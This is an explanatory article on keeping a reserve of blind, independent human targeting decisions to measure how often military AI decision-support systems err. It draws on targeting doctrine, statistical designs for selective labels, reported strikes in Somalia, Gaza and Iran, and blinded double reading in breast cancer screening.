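# Keeping independent human targeting decisions to test machine recommendations

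## What is a reserve of independent human targeting decisions?

Several armed forces now use software in targeting, the process of choosing what to attack. An AI decision-support system analyzes large volumes of intelligence and recommends targets or actions to people, who make the formal decision. A reserve of independent human targeting decisions is a set of decisions about possible targets that people make without seeing the system's recommendation, and that developers keep out of its training data. By comparing these decisions with the system's output, an armed force could estimate how often the system recommends something that is not a lawful target and how often it misses something that is.

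Decision-support systems differ from autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, distinguish the two by how harm occurs. A false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead directly to an attack, while one by a decision-support system does harm only if people act on it. Preventing that harm therefore depends largely on whether those people can recognise a bad recommendation. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue from reports of Israeli operations since October 2023 that such systems are increasingly used in identifying, selecting and nominating targets. According to cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, the American Maven Smart System helps frontline operators identify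 targets and routes those targets through the chain of command for approval.

### From sensor data to a commander's approval

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the last public edition of American joint targeting doctrine, sets out the steps between a sensor and an attack. Details may have changed since, because the Pentagon revised the doctrine in September 2024 and April 2026 without releasing either text, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV.

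*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives an illustrative case of a warehouse with vehicles hidden beside it. The software combines intercepted enemy communications, satellite images of the concealed vehicles and social media posts from civilians who have noticed military movement. It then gives analysts a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the likely harm to civilians and their property. At this stage, detection, the analyst sees the machine's answer before anyone has formed a view of the warehouse unaided.

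The next step is nomination, the proposal that a particular person or object be considered for attack. Staff open an electronic target folder, a linked set of pages in a central repository that holds the intelligence, planning and legal material on the site. (Doctrine also uses "nomination" for a step near the end, when the commanders of the air, land and sea components put forward finished targets for a given period. The software's influence enters at the earlier nomination.) In target development, analysts then establish what the warehouse is, exactly where it is and why it matters to the enemy. Once their work passes quality control, the warehouse joins a list of candidate targets. These analysts work from the folder, so they will see the ranking and the confidence level if the folder includes them.

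Some candidates then go to the intelligence agencies for vetting, which checks whether the nominating unit has characterised the target properly. Vetting is optional. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets that the commander considers at high risk of being mischaracterised or of having both civilian and military uses, and they advise against vetting every target because that would strain the agencies. The agencies' answers do not bind the commander. Vetting comes closer than any other step to an independent second opinion, but the doctrine's description of it does not require the agencies to work without seeing the case already made for the target.

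A validation board then decides whether the warehouse may go on a target list, a component commander nominates it for attack, and the joint force commander approves a prioritised list. Planners also match weapons to the target and estimate collateral damage. Software can be used again at this stage. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's case, it generates the strike options and regenerates them when the target prepares to move. The commander may therefore see machine output about the weapon and the expected harm as well as about the target. When a target appears during current operations, staff follow a shortened version of the same reasoning, and the doctrine allows less detail.

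This sequence does not guarantee that anyone will judge the warehouse independently of the machine's answer. The software and the unit will determine how much of that answer stays in the folder, but it appears so early that later reviewers inherit at least the choice of site. According to NDTV, the April 2026 revision describes current practice as one "in which a human initiates actions" and looks ahead to systems in which AI initiates them and people monitor. It also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. If machines come to start most cases, decisions that begin with a person will be scarce unless someone deliberately reserves them.

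### Validating a target and testing a system

In targeting, "validation" means checking that a candidate target fits the commander's objectives and guidance and that attacking it would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. This meaning is settled and has little to do with software. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) quotes the Pentagon's 2016 manual, which requires that the target's function for the adversary bear on the commander's objectives and that the target meet the requirements of the law of war.

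Engineers also use "validation" for a check on a machine. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) urges states to develop common good practices for "testing, evaluation, verification, and validation" in this sense. The two meanings are easy to confuse, but a board that correctly validates the warehouse has learned almost nothing about how often the system errs, because it has looked at only one site, and only because that site reached the board. Testing the system means measuring its errors over many cases, including cases it never put forward.

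A reserve could be used to test either the algorithm or the team of people and machines that uses it. Blind human decisions can be compared with the raw recommendations to test the algorithm, or with the decisions of staff who saw the recommendations to test the team. *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) observes that discussion has traditionally centred on testing algorithms, with less attention to these teams.

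Suppose a system nominates 50 buildings in a district as weapons stores. Forty are weapons stores, and the other ten are not lawful targets. Those ten are false nominations, or false positives. The district also contains 20 weapons stores that the system did not nominate. These are missed targets, or false negatives. The system's sensitivity, the share of real targets that it finds, is 40 out of 60, or 67 per cent. Staff who carefully review the 50 nominations could in principle catch all ten false ones, but they could not discover any of the 20 missed stores that way. They also could not calculate the sensitivity, because they would not know the total number of real targets.

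Suppose one of the ten is a bakery, and its folder holds last week's photograph of customers queuing outside. An analyst looks at the photograph and still approves the machine's recommendation, which has a confidence level of 95 per cent. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer when other evidence should have led to a different one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) studies this tendency among cadets at the United States Military Academy and members of the public by measuring how they respond to help from an algorithm or a human analyst in a hypothetical target identification task.

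An article in War on the Rocks (2026) uses "automation bias" only for cases where a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the system's recommendation. When options never reach the commander, as with missed targets, it calls the problem "decision space construction". More vigilance by the approver might prevent a strike on the bakery, but it would not help with the 20 missed stores.

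### Two kinds of independence

A human targeting decision is useful for testing the system only if it is independent, meaning that the person made it without seeing the system's answer and the system has not learned from that decision.

The bakery example shows why blindness matters, because if the confidence level influenced the analyst's approval, her agreement with the machine partly reflects the machine's own output. The training condition guards against a less visible form of the same problem. If developers train a system on a thousand analysts' verdicts and then compare its output with those same verdicts, high agreement may show only that the system reproduces its examples. Statisticians avoid this by keeping back a hold-out set, which consists of cases handled without the model's influence and used to test it or, later, to update it. Once developers have trained on a case, it can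 no longer serve as a fresh test of later versions.

Either condition can fail while the other holds. An analyst may judge a site without seeing the machine's recommendation, but her decision may then be used in the next round of training. Or a unit may withhold a file of decisions from the developers, even though analysts made all of them with the recommendation on the screen.

Even a person who meets both conditions is only partly independent if she works from the machine's databases. Suppose an analyst and a system each misidentify 10 sites in every 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same site roughly once in 100. But if five of each one's ten mistakes come from the same five out-of-date records, both will be wrong about at least five sites in 100, and they will agree on those five. Comparing their decisions would still expose the system's misreadings of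 good data, but it would miss bad data almost entirely, so anyone who took agreement for accuracy would be too confident.

Targeting analysts normally work from shared records. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) describe a shared military intelligence database, the Modernized Integrated Database, in which only designated producers may create, change or delete controlled records. Other contributors can submit corrections for review. An analyst who doubts the entry on the warehouse may therefore have to keep working while the entry remains unchanged. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that corrupt or outdated data can pass directly into decisions to use force even when a person remains formally in control.

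The same limit applies to checks for civilian buildings. Palantir, the company behind the Maven Smart System, has a tool that makes operators search for schools, hospitals and housing near a target, but it searches a set of data sources that users have chosen, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. A second operator with the same set will probably have the same gaps. Some targeting experts cited by NDTV would like automated checks against public sites such as Google Maps, presumably in part because the information comes from somewhere else. Complete separation is unrealistic, since two analysts in one war will often depend on the same satellites. But a reserve can include a record of which sources each person used, so that readers know which errors the comparison could have caught.

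### Three forms

Blind double review tests whether the machine's nominations are right. Two people assess the same case, and at least one of them sees neither the machine's output nor the other's verdict. For the bakery, that reviewer would have the photograph and the rest of the intelligence but not the 95 per cent score. If she rejects it and the system had nominated it, the disagreement goes to adjudication, a further decision with more evidence. The queue also has to include sites that the system did not nominate, because a reviewer who knows that every case is a machine nomination already knows the machine's answer, even with the score hidden.

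A human-originated nomination is a target that an analyst proposes from the intelligence, without a prompt from the machine. Analysts have to start without the system's list to check what it left out. Comparing their nominations with the system's for the same area and period reveals targets it may have missed. There are reasons to expect some misses. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe how a system could learn to favour low-value targets that are easy to confirm, or perform poorly against an enemy whose irregular tactics its training did not anticipate. INSS's *Losing the Loop* reports that early decision-support systems in surveillance and reconnaissance have already narrowed the options people perceive before any human review begins.

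A red cell is a separate team that develops targets independently, challenges existing ones or builds test cases. It can test whether the case for a target survives a challenge. Its members might look for an innocent explanation of the vehicles beside the warehouse, or construct a case designed to mislead the software. According to an article in Just Security, protective emblems such as the red cross are a blind spot for targeting systems because developers train the systems mainly to detect signs of threat, on data drawn largely from combat and lawful targets. A red cell could start by putting a marked medical convoy into the test set and checking whether the system nominates it. When the cell challenges an existing nomination, it has to read it, so its judgment is no longer blind. Its findings can show that a kind of error is possible, but they provide little evidence of how common the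 error is because the cell picks its cases for difficulty.

### Who has proposed what

No published text appears to set out the full scheme, with all three forms and both kinds of independence, and no armed force publicly reports running one. Forces keep much of their targeting practice out of public view, so the lack of public accounts is weak evidence about what they do in private. The reserve described here combines parts from different sources into a single design.

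Several published recommendations on military decision support come close to proposing such a reserve. *AI for Military Decision Making* (2025), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes qualifying examinations for operators involved in lethal operations, regular certification of units, and sharing performance metrics with data scientists for continuous testing. A reserve could supply some of those metrics. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) call for guidance and training to ensure critical assessment of the algorithms' outputs. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage, and they call for more testing, including in realistic simulated "military ranges". These measures could improve decisions, but none includes a set of cases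 in which the reviewer does not know the machine's answer, and reviewing every AI-generated target would still leave out targets that the AI never generated.

The reserve also draws on three existing practices. Blind double review is modelled on medicine, where two readers in breast screening programmes examine the same mammogram separately. The hold-out set comes from statistics and machine learning, and militaries have long used red teams.

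Statistics also has a formal design for comparing people's decisions with and without a machine's advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) applies it to judges, who see an algorithmic recommendation in some cases and not in others. The judge's decision in case $i$ is $D_i(1)$ with the recommendation and $D_i(0)$ without it. A judge who has read the recommendation can no longer supply $D_i(0)$, so the design needs cases where the recommendation stays hidden. Researchers can then compare the person alone, the person with the machine, and the machine alone. In these terms, a reserve is a collection of $D_i(0)$ decisions for targeting, kept where the developers cannot train on it.

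## Why do approvals and spot checks not show how often the machine is wrong?

An armed force that uses a decision-support system collects many records of the system's performance. Staff log which nominations they approved and which they rejected, inspectors may look over a sample of the files, and analysts assess the damage after a strike. These records can give a wrong picture of the system's accuracy. The share of nominations that pass review can be very different from the share that are correct, so a system whose nominations pass nine times in ten is not necessarily right nine times in ten.

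### An example with 500 targets

In this invented example, an area holds 500 real targets. The machine nominates 400 objects, of which 320 are real targets and 80 are not. Reviewers check all 400 with the machine's output in view. They reject 20 of the wrong nominations and, by mistake, 16 of the right ones, and approve the rest.

| | Real targets | Not lawful targets | Total on record |
|---|---|---|---|
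| Nominated and approved | 304 | 60 | 364 |
| Nominated and rejected | 16 | 20 | 36 |
| Never nominated | 180 | unknown | none |

The unit has only the figures in the last column. An officer who calculates the approval rate gets 364 out of 400, or 91 per cent, but only 80 per cent of the nominations were right. If she counts every rejection as a machine error, she will put the error rate at 9 per cent when it is 20 per cent. Of the 364 approved objects, 60, or about one in six, are not lawful targets.

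The officer also cannot calculate the system's sensitivity, which is 64 per cent (320 of 500 targets), because the 180 targets it missed do not appear in any record.

Two problems cause these gaps, and fixing one does not fix the other. First, reviewers see the machine's answer before they decide, so their verdicts are not independent of it. Second, people usually learn the truth about an object only if the machine and then the reviewers selected it, which statisticians call the selective labels problem.

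### How the reviewers affect the approval rate

The approval rate depends on the reviewers as much as on the machine. Let $p$ be the share of nominations that are right, $a$ the share of right nominations that reviewers wrongly reject, and $b$ the share of wrong nominations that they wrongly approve. The approval rate is then

$$A = p(1-a) + (1-p)b.$$

In the example, $p$ is 0.80, $a$ is 0.05 and $b$ is 0.75, which gives an $A$ of 0.91. The unit observes only $A$ of these four quantities, so very different systems can produce the same figure. A machine that was right about 380 of its 400 nominations would also get 364 approvals if its reviewers caught all 20 errors and wrongly rejected 16 real targets.

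The approval rate also changes little when the machine gets worse. Suppose the machine's accuracy falls from 80 to 60 per cent, perhaps because the enemy has changed tactics, while the reviewers behave as before. The error rate doubles, but approvals fall only from 91 to 87 per cent. If accuracy instead stays at 80 per cent but the reviewers grow tired and approve every wrong nomination, approvals rise to 96 per cent. An officer who sees the rate go up cannot tell whether the software has improved or the review has become careless.

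Automation bias could explain the high value of $b$, and experiments have found the same tendency in radiologists. But $b$ could also be high because the evidence is poor, and the approval rate does not distinguish between these explanations either.

A spot check can miss errors just as the first review did. Suppose an inspector draws 50 of the 364 approved files at random, and about eight of them are false nominations. If she can see the machine's score and the first reviewer's approval, and she notices one false nomination in four as the first reviewers did, she will find two. She might then report an error rate of 4 per cent when the true rate is about 16 per cent.

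Hiding the score and the earlier approval from the inspector would help, but even if she found all eight, she would have measured only the approved list. To estimate the machine's 20 per cent error rate, she would have to sample from all 400 nominations, including those the reviewers rejected. That sample would still not include the 180 missed targets.

### Outcomes known only for selected cases

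The selective labels problem is easiest to see in a criminal court. A judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a promise to return or to require cash bail. If the judge releases the person, the court will eventually learn whether the person committed a new crime. If the judge requires bail, nobody learns what the person would have done if released without it. The court can therefore discover mistaken releases but not mistaken demands for bail.

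In targeting, a decision to attack is the one most likely to produce evidence of whether it was right. After a strike, analysts may see secondary explosions that indicate stored weapons, or relatives may report civilian deaths. A unit has little reason to return to the 36 rejected objects, so the 16 real targets among them stay hidden unless the enemy reveals them, as do the 180 real targets that the machine missed.

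Even after a strike, the parties often dispute the outcome. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, a database kept by a group that monitors civilian harm, puts civilian deaths from American actions there at between 91 and 167, while American forces have confirmed five. The US Africa Command announced that a strike on 2 August 2018 had killed four militants and no civilians (The Intercept, 2019). Amnesty International interviewed seven people about the strike, including witnesses, but the command concluded in an internal assessment that the allegations of civilian harm were not credible. A unit would count far fewer errors if it took its labels from the official findings than if it took them from Airwars.

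It can also be hard to decide whose error it was, as a strike in Syria shows. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in 2019, software from Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the Maven Smart System, detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the vehicle was carrying three farm labourers home from work at an olive press. Two died and the third, a man named Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

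If Barakat's account is right, the attack was a mistake, but it does not appear as one in the official record. The software may have been correct in a narrow sense, since there was a vehicle where it detected one. People then decided the vehicle was a threat. A fair test of the machine would need to record its output about the object as well as what happened afterwards.

Outsiders usually cannot find out whether software played any part in a strike. Airwars and The Independent asked the US military whether AI had caused the error in a strike on 2 February 2024 that killed a young man, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. A spokesperson replied that an internal investigation had found no indication that staff used AI at any point in the targeting process. That answer may be accurate, but only the military can check the investigation behind it.

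### Hiding the recommendation at random

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, by the statistician Kosuke Imai and his co-authors, compares judges' decisions with and without a computer's recommendation. To deal with selective labels, the researchers use a random draw to determine which recommendations the judge sees. The judge makes the final decision in both groups, so a court can run the trial without giving the algorithm any authority. The researchers then track what the defendants do.

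The researchers distinguish two kinds of error. A false negative is a release followed by a new crime. A false positive is a demand for cash bail from someone who would not have committed a new crime if released. The researchers can count false negatives in both groups because they know what the released defendants did, but they cannot count false positives in either group.

They can, however, work out how much the recommendation changes the number of false positives. Because the draw is random, the share of defendants who would stay out of trouble if released is the same in both groups, apart from chance. The judge either releases each of these people, correctly, or wrongly requires bail. Write $p_{00}(1)$ for the share of all cases that are correct releases when the judge sees the recommendation, and $p_{01}(1)$ for the share that are wrongful demands for bail. Write $p_{00}(0)$ and $p_{01}(0)$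 for the same shares when the judge does not see it. Then

$$p_{01}(1) + p_{00}(1) = p_{01}(0) + p_{00}(0),$$

and therefore

$$p_{01}(1) - p_{01}(0) = p_{00}(0) - p_{00}(1).$$

We can observe everything on the right-hand side of the second equation. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, and judges correctly release 600 without the recommendation and 630 with it. The recommendation must then have prevented 30 wrongful demands for bail. It might have reduced them from 150 to 120 or from 250 to 220, and we cannot tell which from this design.

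The researchers combine the two errors into one measure of risk by weighting false positives relative to false negatives. The choice of weight would matter a great deal in targeting, where a false nomination can lead forces to bomb a bakery and a missed target can leave a weapons store intact.

The results depend on several assumptions:

- Who sees the recommendation must depend only on chance, or on case details that the researchers have recorded, and every case must have some chance of falling in either group.
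- The recommendation may affect the outcome only through the judge's decision. This would fail if a judge told defendants about their scores and they behaved differently as a result.
- Seeing the recommendation in one case must not affect the judge's decision in another. The researchers used only first arrests to make this more plausible.

The researchers do not need to assume that the judge's own decisions are random, or that they know everything the judge considered. This is a considerable advantage, because judges respond to things that are never recorded in a dataset.

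The design identifies the difference in risk between people deciding with the machine and people deciding without it, but not the risk of either one. It gives only a range for the difference between the machine alone and the human decisions, because no group has the machine making the decisions. When the machine would have released someone and the judge required bail, we don't know what that person would have done if released without it. The range tends to be narrower when the judge and the machine agree more often.

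The researchers applied the method to 1,891 first-arrest cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges could receive a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment. The judge agreed with the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it (standard error 2.0), but the researchers found no significant improvement in the accuracy of the decisions. They estimated that following the recommendations automatically would have led to more unnecessary demands for bail than the judge made. The data were interim, covering around 40 per cent of the enrolled cases, and the researchers present the results as an illustration of the method.

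If the court had tracked only how often judges agreed with the tool, it might have concluded that the tool was helping. The trial could separate agreement from accuracy because it included cases in which the judge had not seen the score. Bail hearings are very different from targeting decisions, so we can learn little about analysts from the size of the effect, but the reasoning about agreement applies better.

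No armed force has publicly reported a trial of this kind on targeting decisions. In principle the same algebra would work in reverse, with outcomes coming from attacked sites instead of released defendants. But no one should bomb doubtful sites to obtain data, and a unit could instead gather more intelligence to settle each case. If it did this for both approved and rejected cases, it would avoid the selective labels problem for those cases and could calculate error rates directly.

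Some of the assumptions would be harder to meet. A nomination can prompt a unit to send a drone to the site, so the nomination changes the evidence as well as the decision. Cases also affect one another, because an analyst who has seen the recommendations for half a street may guess the rest. And if the unit randomises only among the machine's nominations, the trial leaves out the targets the machine missed.

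### The checks that armed forces describe

In a statement that the Guardian published in April 2024, Israel's military said that its directives require analysts to conduct "independent examinations" to verify that identified targets meet the definitions in international law and the military's own further restrictions. "Independent" appears to mean that analysts reach their own conclusions. The military did not say in the statement that they must do so without seeing the system's output, and they start from a target that someone or something has already identified. Their examinations may help to meet the legal duty to verify targets, but the machine's output could still influence their verdicts.

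Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine in April 2024 that staff had manually checked a random sample of several hundred people marked as militants by Lavender and found about 90 per cent of the markings correct. He cited unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The Israeli military describes Lavender as a database and not a list of approved targets.

A random sample of a system's selections is better evidence than an approval rate, because it includes selections that later reviewers would have rejected. But because every case in the sample came from the machine, the people checking it know what the machine concluded about each one. They may also rely on the same intelligence that the machine used. The sample also excludes anyone the system overlooked, so it can't be used to estimate how many targets the system missed.

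Accounts of American practice raise doubts about how much scrutiny an approval involves. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) relays a story from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and author of a book on Project Maven. An army artillery targeter who was at first sceptical of the system came round to it, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on the screen, with little idea of why the machine had flagged them. Manson also says that the Maven Smart System went from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 after the military added large language models.

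One targeter's experience does not establish how most targeters work, and he may have accepted the targets because they were good. A log of his clicks would show a high approval rate, but not whether he had examined the evidence.

The bombing of the Shajareh Tayyebeh school during the 2026 war on Iran illustrates a mistake that ordinary checks can miss. According to a preliminary US Central Command assessment cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, American intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long been a school. The article adds that the site went onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the New York Times that human error, not new technology, was the likely cause.

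A second reviewer or an inspector using the same map could have approved the school as a target in good faith. The error became public because the building was full of children. A strike on an empty building that the map had also mislabelled might never have become known. Relying on errors that become public gives a biased picture of how common errors are and which kinds occur.

### What the Somalia figures can and cannot show

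Researchers without access to the military's records can try to infer the effect of targeting software from the harm that follows its introduction. Namir Shabibi tried this for Somalia in an investigation that Airwars and The Intercept published in November 2026. Manson had reported that Maven reached Baledogle Airbase, where American special forces were stationed, in December 2017. Maven then consisted mainly of computer vision software, which detects objects such as people and vehicles in images and drone video. The investigation compares the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after.

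Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a news summary of the investigation, reports that Airwars documented 64 alleged American strikes in the earlier period and 153 in the later one. The minimum number of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79. Roughly one strike in seven reportedly killed or injured civilians before Maven, and more than one in five did afterwards.

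Much of the increase in deaths accompanied the increase in strikes. The earlier period had about 0.39 documented deaths per strike. At that rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the larger number of strikes corresponds to 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike corresponds to the other 19. The evidence for a rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is also statistically weak. The reported rates fit about 9 harmful strikes out of 64 in the earlier period and 31 out of 153 in the later one. If the risk had stayed the same, a gap at least that large would occur by chance more than one time in four.

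Maven may still have contributed to the 35 deaths by increasing the number of strikes, since it was meant partly to find more targets and speed up the targeting cycle. Shabibi notes that the increase in strikes is consistent with those goals. But one would also expect it from the change in American policy at the time.

Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and allowed officers lower in the chain of command to approve strikes. The military also used private contractors more extensively. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 48 American strikes in Somalia during Barack Obama's eight years in office and 219 during Trump's first four.

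One strike from the later period shows how the new rules and human mistakes could lead to deaths. On 1 April 2018, an American drone killed Luul Dahir Mohamed and her four-year-old daughter Mariam, who had accepted a ride in a pickup truck. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) describes a task force that watched live footage and carefully logged each adult male who got in or out, but mistook the woman and child for an adult male. The strike took place under the loosened rules, and the Pentagon's inquiry found that some of the personnel were confused and inexperienced. A comparison of total deaths before and after Maven's arrival would count these two in the later period, whether or not the software played any part in them.

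Comparing the totals doesn't show whether Maven increased or reduced deaths. If the policy changes alone would have raised the two-year toll to 50, Maven added 29 deaths to reach the observed 79, but if they alone would have raised it to 100, Maven prevented 21.

The Intercept (2025) reports that after Trump relaxed the targeting principles in his first term, counts of civilian casualties also rose across American war zones, including Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and Yemen. This suggests that policy mattered. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* likewise reports an investigation of 884 air operations that linked civilian harm to the rules on authorising strikes. But Maven also reached Iraq and Syria, in December 2017, so we cannot tell from either country what the new rules would have done without it.

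There is also no list of the strikes that involved Maven, because that information is classified. If staff used it in 10 of the 153 strikes, it could hardly explain the whole change, but if they used it in 140, it could. The only accuracy figures in the coverage come from Manson's book. According to Bot Mutiny, she reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times with less than 10 per cent. These figures may not apply to Somalia, since developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of footage from there, though Lawfare's review of the book mentions early mishaps in the fight against Somali militants.

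Even a perfect estimate of Maven's effect on civilian deaths would not give the software's error rate, because deaths also depend on the people, the weapons and the rules. A strike on a correctly identified target can kill people nearby, and a false detection harms no one if an analyst dismisses it.

Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, concludes only that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. He also acknowledges the other causes and says that secrecy makes it almost impossible to establish AI's role across enough cases. Palantir told the reporters that its technology is critical to protecting civilians, a claim the Somalia figures neither support nor refute.

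Before-and-after studies can mislead even when the records are open. The supplement to *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* describes four such studies of court reforms that included or accompanied the Public Safety Assessment. Two found more releases with no matching change in missed court dates or new crimes. A third found that missed court dates fell from 30 to 24 per cent and new crimes from 20 to 15 per cent, while the fourth found a long-term rise in missed court dates. Courts usually adopted the assessment along with other reforms, just as the United States introduced Maven in Somalia alongside new rules. To separate the software's effect from that of the rules, investigators would need to know which strikes involved Maven and compare them with similar decisions that staff made without it, in the same months and under the same rules.

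## What has blinded reading in breast screening shown?

In breast screening, as in targeting, experts search many images for something rare, and nobody knows at the time what they have missed. Many European programmes have two people read every mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, so researchers have been able to measure what happens when one reader can see another's verdict, or a computer's. Their studies together cover more than a million women. The parallel is limited because a biopsy can settle whether a woman has cancer, but there is often no equivalent test for what a building was used for.

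### How double reading works

A screening programme invites women without symptoms for regular mammograms, every 18 months to two years in Sweden and every three years in England. Two readers, usually radiologists, each decide whether the images look suspicious. If neither reader finds them suspicious, the woman gets an all-clear. If both do, the programme normally recalls her for more imaging and, if the suspicion remains, a biopsy.

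When the two readers disagree, some programmes always recall the woman. Others use arbitration, in which a third reader or a group decides, or a consensus discussion between two radiologists. Double reading doesn't always produce two independent opinions, because some programmes let the second reader see the first reader's decision. Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm shows it, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, while Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in the same city hides it.

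A second reader adds a lot of work for each extra cancer found. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (2023), cite a meta-analysis that estimated double reading finds 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, a programme that screens 100,000 women needs 100,000 additional readings to find 44 more cancers.

Some of the cancers that screening misses are found before the next appointment, perhaps because the woman notices a lump. Doctors call a cancer diagnosed between two screening rounds an interval cancer. Programmes can count interval cancers from medical records, even though the women had all received an all-clear, so they have a check on missed cases. The unit in the earlier example had no such check for its 180 missed targets.

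The check is imperfect because some interval cancers were not visible at screening. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021), two radiologists reviewed the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers and sorted them into true negatives, minimal signs and false negatives. In retrospective studies of this kind, about 20 to 30 per cent of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the earlier images.

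Studies of blinding have hidden different things from the reader, and a result about one does not automatically hold for another:

- Dutch and English researchers compared second readers who could see the first radiologist's decision with second readers who could not. No AI was involved.
- In a Stockholm trial called ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and an AI read the same examinations, and the radiologists could not see the AI's verdict.
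- In MASAI, a trial in southern Sweden, radiologists in one group saw the AI's risk score and its marks on the image while they read.

### Hiding the first radiologist's decision

Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues (2015), in *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading*, studied 87,487 mammograms from the south of the Netherlands. Between July 2009 and July 2011, the programme alternated each month between showing second readers the first reader's decision and hiding it. The programme recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed, and the researchers followed the screened women for two years to count interval cancers.

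Sensitivity was 83 per cent with blinded reading and 76 per cent without. Blinding also produced more false alarms. For every 10,000 women, it led to about 50 more recalls and about six fewer interval cancers. The researchers recommended blinded reading despite the extra recalls.

Any disagreement led to a recall, so a second reader could add to the cancers found only by flagging one that the first reader had cleared. The higher sensitivity of blinded reading therefore suggests that second readers who could see an all-clear were more inclined to agree with it.

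Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, found a different pattern in the records of 1,119,191 women at 43 English screening centres. The centres' software can mask the first reader's opinion by showing only the word "Entered". When the first reader had recalled a woman at her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7 per cent of the time if the decision was visible and 69.8 per cent if it was masked. When the first reader had cleared her, the second reader recalled her about 2.3 per cent of the time in both conditions. Second readers seem to have been influenced by seeing a recall but not by seeing an all-clear.

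English centres send disagreements to arbitration, so a second reader who goes along with a doubtful recall removes a chance to reconsider it. The accuracy figures fit this explanation. Sensitivity was nearly the same with and without blinding (82.4 and 82.6 per cent). Specificity, the share of women without cancer who are not recalled, was slightly higher with blinding (96.9 against 96.7 per cent). That difference would mean about 2,100 fewer unnecessary recalls per million women without cancer.

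The English evidence covers many women, but it is weakened because the researchers did not assign blinding at random and most centres used only one of the two methods. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded, even though first readers never had an earlier decision to look at. Knowing that an unblinded colleague would see their decisions may have changed how they read, but differences between the centres could also explain part of the gap.

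Arbitration can undo the gains from blinding. The Dutch team asked a third reader to settle its readers' disagreements in retrospect. According to Cooper and colleagues, sensitivity would then have been 76 per cent with blinded reading and 72.7 per cent without. The third reader would have dismissed many of the additional cancers that blinded second readers had flagged. *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader*, by Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues, found that arbitrating only the disagreements over low-suspicion findings reduced recalls without reducing sensitivity. The adjudicator in a targeting reserve could likewise overrule a blind reviewer who was right.

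When the Dutch programme changed from film to digital images, it also planned to use blinded reading to monitor every radiologist. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (2009) describes a system that would record each reader's score separately for this purpose.

### When the computer's answer is wrong

In England, seeing a colleague's decision had a modest effect of about five percentage points. Experiments with wrong computer suggestions have found much larger effects. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a rating that supposedly came from an AI. The ratings used BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

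When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8 per cent for inexperienced radiologists, 24.8 per cent for moderately experienced ones and 45.5 per cent for very experienced ones.

The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. All the radiologists in the experiment also saw a suggestion for every mammogram, so we cannot tell how many of the 12 they would have got wrong without one.

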